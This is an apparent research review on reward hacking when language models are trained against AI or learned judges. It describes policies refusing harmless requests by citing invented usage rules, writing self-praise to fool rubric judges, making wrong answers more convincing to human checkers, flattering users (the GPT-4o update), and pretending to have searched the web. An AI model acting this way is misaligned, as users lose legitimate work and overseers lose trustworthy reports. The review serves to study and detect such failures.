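A periodic check has to use enough prompts to reveal the decline. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 points, as large as the whole medical decline. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1 point. Using the same prompts each time also helps, because differences in their difficulty cancel out. The highest of 30 noisy scores still probably overstates that checkpoint's quality slightly, so a developer should test the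 chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

Checks can catch even a sudden collapse if the developer saves the policy at each one and can return to an earlier version. They can also work despite some errors in the reference judge. Scoring every answer 5 points too high, for example, doesn't move the peak in its scores. But errors that grow as the policy changes cause problems. If the reference judge gives padded answers higher scores and the answers become more padded, its scores may keep rising after quality has started to fall.

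Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared two reference judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the training judges. The other was a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those data, and using it revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. A larger judge is therefore not necessarily independent of the training judges. Independence isn't enough if both judges apply the same incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained policy only when it used the rubric, so its judgments with the rubric would have given no reason to stop training.

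Checks based on averages can also miss rare but serious failures. If one answer in a thousand contains dangerous medical advice, a check of 300 answers has about a 74% chance of including none of them.

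## Can a policy that fools its training judge also fool other judges?

A reference judge can reveal a decline only if the policy hasn't learned to fool that judge too. In experiments by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, a policy trained against one judge learned to fool a much larger reference judge, even though training never directly rewarded it for doing so.

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers to everyday instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, reasoning at length before each score. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. A further stage of reinforcement learning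 mainly taught them to format their output correctly.

The researchers then trained policies against these judges for up to 1,200 updates, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

### High scores for refusing the task

With judges that didn't reason, the reference score followed the familiar pattern of peaking and then falling steeply, while most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against that judge with KL penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and the reference score declined in every case.

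With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. A developer who saw only these scores would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The answers showed that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on self-improvement, by citing an invented usage rule, then added text approving of its own refusal. In the example that the researchers describe in detail, gpt-oss-120b treated the rule as real and gave the refusal full marks. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers the researchers read.

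The researchers had tried to prevent such manipulation after preliminary runs produced answers written to influence the judge. In the judge's instructions, they marked where each answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat any manipulative answer as very poor. After finding the new strategy, they added warnings specifically about it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

### Agreement didn't predict the outcome

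Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched those of gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares this agreement with how the reference score changed during policy training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score during policy training |
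|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
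| 8B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a decline, while one with agreement almost four points lower did not. Three judges with agreement of about 86 led to three different outcomes. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor predictor of what happened when a policy trained against the judge.

The comparisons suggest that gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was the important factor. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing its examples, and the judge that received rubrics from gpt-oss-120b but gave its score immediately all led to the usual decline. The policies' reference scores also improved with the length of the reasoning, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens in the short, medium and long versions.

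Copying the reasoning didn't stop the policies from declining when the judge had 1.7 billion parameters, though they declined less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. An ordinary Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned but wasn't trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores produced only a small improvement in the reference score.

### How a better copy can hide the failure

These results make sense if a judge's errors have two parts, one that it shares with the reference judge and one of its own. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality, a shared error and a private error, all independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer with a proxy score of 6 gets, on average, 2 points from each component. The reference judge counts the quality and the shared error, so it gives the answer about 4. The developer can tell from this 2-point gap that the training judge is overrating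 the answer.

Now suppose that better training removes the private error. A proxy score of 6 then consists of 3 points of quality and 3 points of shared error, and the reference judge also gives the answer about 6. The training judge and the expected quality of the answer have both improved. But because the two judges now roughly agree, comparing their scores no longer gives a warning, even though half of the score is still error.

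Training the small judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have had a similar effect. It could have removed exploits that worked only on the small judges, leaving the policy to find ones that also worked on gpt-oss-120b. Quality still rises in the Gaussian example, but the Llama policy ended up doing none of the work, so its shared exploit must have been closely tied to bad answers.

This explanation also limits what the experiment shows. Liu and colleagues evaluated the policies with the same model they had used to train the judges, which made exploits likely to transfer. A reference judge that was not used to train the training judge would be a harder test.

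### Transfer to GPT-4.1

The researchers tested the Llama policy against such a judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark of 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 difficult prompts about subjects such as software engineering and mathematics. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, whereas the training judge had scored answers one at a time.

The policy won 89.6% of comparisons in creative writing, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). On the hard prompts, where the baseline was a stronger reasoning model, it won 39.1%. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation won 36.4% in creative writing and 8.2% on the hard prompts. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style.

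Another Llama policy did even better after training with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, or 99.2% and 97.2% without the style correction. The policy invented requirements in its answers and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and penalize the competing answer for ignoring them.

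Transfer was weaker for the policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2. Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences between the starting models. The result shows that an exploit can still work with a new judge, new prompts and a different scoring method, but because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, it doesn't show that the exploit can fool a judge from another company.

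### Judges from other model families

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested transfer between model families on grade-school math, where the policy's true accuracy could be measured against an answer key. A Qwen3-4B model answered problems and judged its own answers without seeing the key. Zhou then used DPO to make the accepted answers more likely, and repeated the process once.

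The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's scores didn't become inflated. This suggests the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

Zhou then gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge passed, and the difference t − f between its pass rates for correct and wrong answers.

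| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before | Wrong answers passed, after | t − f, before | t − f, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that the Llama judge passed rose by only nine percentage points, compared with 26 for the training judge, so the policy's ability to fool judges transferred only partly between model families. But the Llama judge also passed fewer correct answers, and its t − f fell by more than two thirds.

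Requiring all three families to agree gave little protection, and the panel still passed 55% of wrong answers after training. It would have passed about 47% if the judges' mistakes had been independent. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge's high error rate, and their tendency to err on the same answers made it somewhat worse. Training directly against the panel's unanimous verdict didn't solve the problem either.

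These conditions were unusually favourable to the exploit. Zhou deliberately had the policy answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that could be made to look right. When the policy reasoned step by step, its accuracy started at 84%, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the policy's accuracy by only about nine percentage points. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate policy leaves less room for this failure.

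Wrong answers could pass without invented rules or strange text. In Zhou's experiment, they were cleanly presented but contained arithmetic errors. In Wang's example, a policy that did show its reasoning correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. This worked much better than adding more judges, and the judge passed 1.2% of wrong answers. When Zhou only told the judge to solve the problem again and compare, it passed 72%, probably because seeing the policy's answer influenced its solution. A judge that worked out its answer independently continued to reject wrong answers when it was used as the training reward.

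This solution requires answers that can match exactly. A good essay can differ from the judge's own essay, so the judge can't reject it for not matching. For the hard prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 also has to write its own answer before judging, but it then compares two open-ended answers with each other. The policy trained with the pairwise judge still won 86.2% of those comparisons.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

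Transfer would be less surprising if models already tended to make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this tendency in 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so the researchers used a measure called CAPA, which compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

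CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement would be 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, CAPA is about 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their top choices.

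CAPA was higher among more capable models, even when they came from different developers. The researchers also found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Choosing a judge from outside the policy's family may therefore leave some of this bias in place. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models' mistakes overlapped more when the models were accurate or shared a developer or architecture.

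Shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel has an effective size of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective size is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, so adding similar judges eventually has almost no effect.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective size of a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives an effective size of 2.2. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's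 majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Better ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. But many of these items were ambiguous enough to divide the human annotators, so a judge that disagreed with most annotators wasn't always clearly wrong.

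Newer judges are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer is known to be better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs, both would err on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one judge was wrong, the other would also be wrong about 60% of the time.

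Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since every accurate judge appears wrong on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues made ten weaker judges by giving each of five open models two different prompts, and found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among them. This is weaker evidence for judges with an error rate of only 8%, because a few bad labels could account for much of their apparent error.

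Weaker judges can be useful on a panel because they make different mistakes from stronger ones. The average correlation between the errors of a leading model and an open one was only 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five open models had an effective size of 3.8, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. But weaker judges also make more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority verdict of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

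Models also share errors outside judging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation would arise with any forecasters, because an unexpected event makes them all wrong in the same direction. The judging experiments are therefore more relevant to training.

All these correlations come from ordinary questions and answers, while training produces answers selected for high scores. The correlations make transfer plausible but aren't enough to predict how often it will happen. Zhou's experiment is stronger evidence because it tested new judges on answers that training had optimized.

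### What is a plateau worth if only models confirm it?

In the invented plateau example from the beginning, the reference score stayed at 6.2 through the second half of training. Without the human ratings, this could equally mean that quality had also stopped changing or that it had fallen to 5 while the policy learned to get undeserved points from both judges. A flat reference score rules out a decline in quality only if the reference judge would have given the worse outputs lower scores.

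Agreement from a second or third judge is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges may make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a policy has kept its quality. A judge would give a favourable verdict 90% of the time if the policy had kept its quality and 20% of the time if it hadn't. One favourable verdict raises the probability to 82%. Three independent ones would raise it to 99%, but three from judges that always make the same mistakes would leave it at 82%. Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Even with a panel of models from three companies, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, a developer needs some evidence that the models don't share the training judge's blind spots.

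A falling reference score is easier to trust than a flat or rising one. Training rewards whatever the training judge overrates, and if the reference judge shares that error, its score will be too high. A decline that appears despite this bias is probably real, unless the reference judge is penalising a harmless change in style. The declines in earlier experiments are therefore still good evidence that quality fell, but some of the apparent plateaus and improvements need another kind of check.

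Short runs offer some protection. The rapid rise in the reference score came after 700 to 1,000 updates, while several successful rubric experiments stopped at 100 to 300. But Zhou's policy produced errors that transferred between families after only two rounds of training, so a short run doesn't guarantee that a model's approval is reliable.

Checks that don't rely on another overall judgement can expose some of these failures with little effort. A program that counted refusals would have flagged the Llama policy, and reading a handful of its answers was enough to see the problem. Wrong sums are easy to find with an answer key, but long, plausible answers to open questions are harder to check, because a reader may need expert knowledge and considerable time to find what the judges missed.

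## Have hidden failures reached human evaluators and released products?

Anyone who read a few answers from the Llama policy that Liu and colleagues trained could see that it had failed, because the answers were refusals instead of essays. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a failure that was harder to detect, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them.

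They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the policy read a long passage from the QuALITY dataset, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges averaging 34 tests each. They measured the policy's true accuracy with the answer key in the first task and the full set of tests in the second.

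Wen and colleagues used training rewards that stood in for human judgment. For the reading task, they used two learned reward models in separate runs. The task-specific model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the general one imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

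Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the trained or the untrained policy. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Human error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
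| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed. With the general reward model it stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. After training against the task-specific reward model, the readers were right less often than if they had guessed at random.

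The trained policies invented more plausible evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the students wrote and were also harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true accuracy instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

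### From human feedback to AI judges

None of these rewards came from a prompted language model or a rubric. The reward models were trained on human judgements and could have picked up some human weaknesses, which may be why the exploits also worked on people. An AI judge might have different weaknesses. For example, gpt-oss-120b accepted invented rules, which would fool few users.

People probably share other weaknesses with AI judges. A hurried reader could easily miss a wrong sum at the end of a neat solution, as the judges in Wang and Zhou's experiments did. Human review helps most when people and the judge make different mistakes, but a developer can't assume they do.

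### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the policy and the reward models lacked information they needed. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and found that 86% to 88% lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage at all, only the question, the two options and the policy's argument. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognize it, so they could reward arguments only for being persuasive.

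Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't improve, but it can't fully explain the original decline. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to missing information, but the choice of model or the reasoning step must have contributed too.

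*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's side. According to the reply, many companies shorten training texts, and withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because five thousand tokens would take most people about fifteen minutes to read and the evaluators had three. But the original paper didn't mention either choice, and it presented the setup as standard practice.

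The critique leaves much of the original evidence unrefuted. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming setting, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

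People approved more wrong answers after training, whatever caused the policy to write them. It is unclear how often this happens when the judge can check the facts. An AI judge that grades a summary without seeing the source, or a research report without opening its citations, has much the same limitation as the original reward models. Giving the judge the source may help more than making it better at evaluating arguments.

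### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

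The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included better use of memory, newer data and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Most of the evidence before release was favourable. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, though its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It released the update because users had reacted positively.

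OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the unmodified update for about three days, and some had a modified version for a day or two longer.

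### Fact and conjecture in OpenAI's accounts

These events are documented, but OpenAI's explanation of their cause is more tentative. In its first account, OpenAI said simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In its second, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account describes a training run without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

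The explanation is plausible because a small change in weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has 10% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.69 to 0.63. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.67. These numbers are invented, but they show how giving a useful signal more weight can do harm even if the signal itself doesn't change.

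Neither account identifies an AI judge as the cause. The new signal came from users, and OpenAI doesn't say what produced the primary signal. The incident is better evidence about evaluation than about AI feedback, because the update passed the automated tests and pleased the people who tried it, much as the policies in Wen's experiment pleased their evaluators.

OpenAI said that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but employees gave journalists a somewhat different account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that users in the tests were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI chose. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the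 employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests, and the failure was partly in deciding which evidence to trust.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and expert testers' impressions. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

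Restoring the old model was quick, but it may not have fully fixed the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the restored version, from March, had problems with sycophancy too. A rollback recovers only the quality the earlier checkpoint had, and without a test for sycophancy, OpenAI couldn't easily tell how sycophantic the March version was.

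### Longer answers from a model judge

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gives one of the clearest reports of a developer's AI judge rewarding the wrong thing. MiniMax trained its M1 model partly on about 25,000 general tasks whose answers couldn't be checked with fixed rules. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to judge, compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. The reward model favored longer answers over shorter ones that might have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

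MiniMax first tried to correct the judge before reinforcement learning began by varying the lengths and sources of its training examples, adding examples designed to expose its weaknesses and changing its architecture. These measures frequently failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning, even though the company had tested the judge against human verdicts. Liu and colleagues measured the same gap between a judge's accuracy on fixed answers and its usefulness in training.

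MiniMax then monitored length throughout training. If answers grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, it recalibrated the judge immediately. It also limited how far extreme scores could affect the policy. MiniMax released the model and says it managed the length problem. But it doesn't say how much longer the answers became, how often it had to intervene or how much bias remained, so the report is evidence that the failure could be detected, but not of how well the fixes worked.

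Correcting length bias can also introduce a new error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a common method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all the answers in AlpacaEval, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation for three of four leading reward models reversed to favour shorter answers and became stronger than before. On grade-school math problems, all four favoured longer answers more strongly than before. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so these biases can affect them, but a developer who checked only the overall correlation would think the bias had gone.

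### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed the increase while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users. A safety researcher had seen a few of the creatures and asked for those words to be included in the investigation. The increase didn't look alarming at the time.

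The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks that did and didn't mention the creatures. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

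The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where training had rewarded it. As mentions of creatures increased under that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used for a later stage of training GPT-5.5. Some of the text OpenAI reused this way was written by models, so the next model could learn a habit from an earlier run.

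OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5. That model mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex.

The damage was slight, which supports the view that degradation is graceful. But it took months to find the cause, even though anyone could detect the habit by searching for a word. A tendency to sound slightly too certain could spread in the same way and would be harder to count. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model, a program or something else produced the faulty reward. The case therefore shows how a reward can teach an unwanted habit, but it doesn't show that an AI judge was responsible.

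### Claims that replace the work

Some learned habits go beyond style. Jayjader, a commenter on an online forum, quotes what appears to be OpenAI's description of "Calculator Hacking" in GPT-5.1. According to the quoted passage, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The passage also says that this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at release. A forum quotation is weak evidence for the details, and the reported cause was a bug rather than a judge's mistake.

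*OPD Before RL* (October 2026) describes a research run in which a model judged a policy trained with rubrics. The policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give these answers high scores. By update 600, on 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers earned full credit, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, whose models also wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric judges.

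Wang and colleagues had to reward this kind of self-praise deliberately in CHERRL, but here it appeared without an added bonus. *OPD Before RL* used a stricter prompt to regrade 3,082 suspicious answers, which had originally earned about 83% of the available credit. The prompt told the judge not to give credit for self-praise alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. It was easy to write once the researchers knew what to look for, but it may not be enough for every judge, since similar warnings failed with gpt-oss-120b.

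### Which failures become public

These cases can't be used to estimate how often training against an AI judge fails. A developer can describe only the failures it has found, and has little reason to report on a run in which nothing unusual happened.

Suppose developers carry out 100 training runs, of which 80 succeed, 10 fail visibly and 10 fail without anyone noticing. If they publish half of the visible failures and 5% of the successes, the public will read about five failures and four successes. More than half of the published runs will have failed, compared with 20% of all runs, and none of the hidden failures will appear. The published record can therefore make training look less reliable than it is and its failures look easier to detect than they are.

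Publicity also affects which failures developers explain. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after a public backlash. It explained the goblins in the same week that a document it had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub revealed the instruction not to mention them, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports. A flattering chatbot and a fondness for goblins are easy to notice and quote. Subtly worse medical advice would attract less attention, and a developer might never connect it to a reward.

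Millions of people use models that have had this kind of training, so severe and obvious collapse probably isn't common in released models. But continued use is much weaker evidence about errors that users can't detect, and it doesn't show how many failed runs developers discarded before release.

Measuring behaviour systematically, instead of waiting for complaints, can reduce the bias. OpenAI's researchers tried to do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. It also predicted better than tests with deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare them. These samples are small, and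 researchers can still only measure misbehaviour they recognize.
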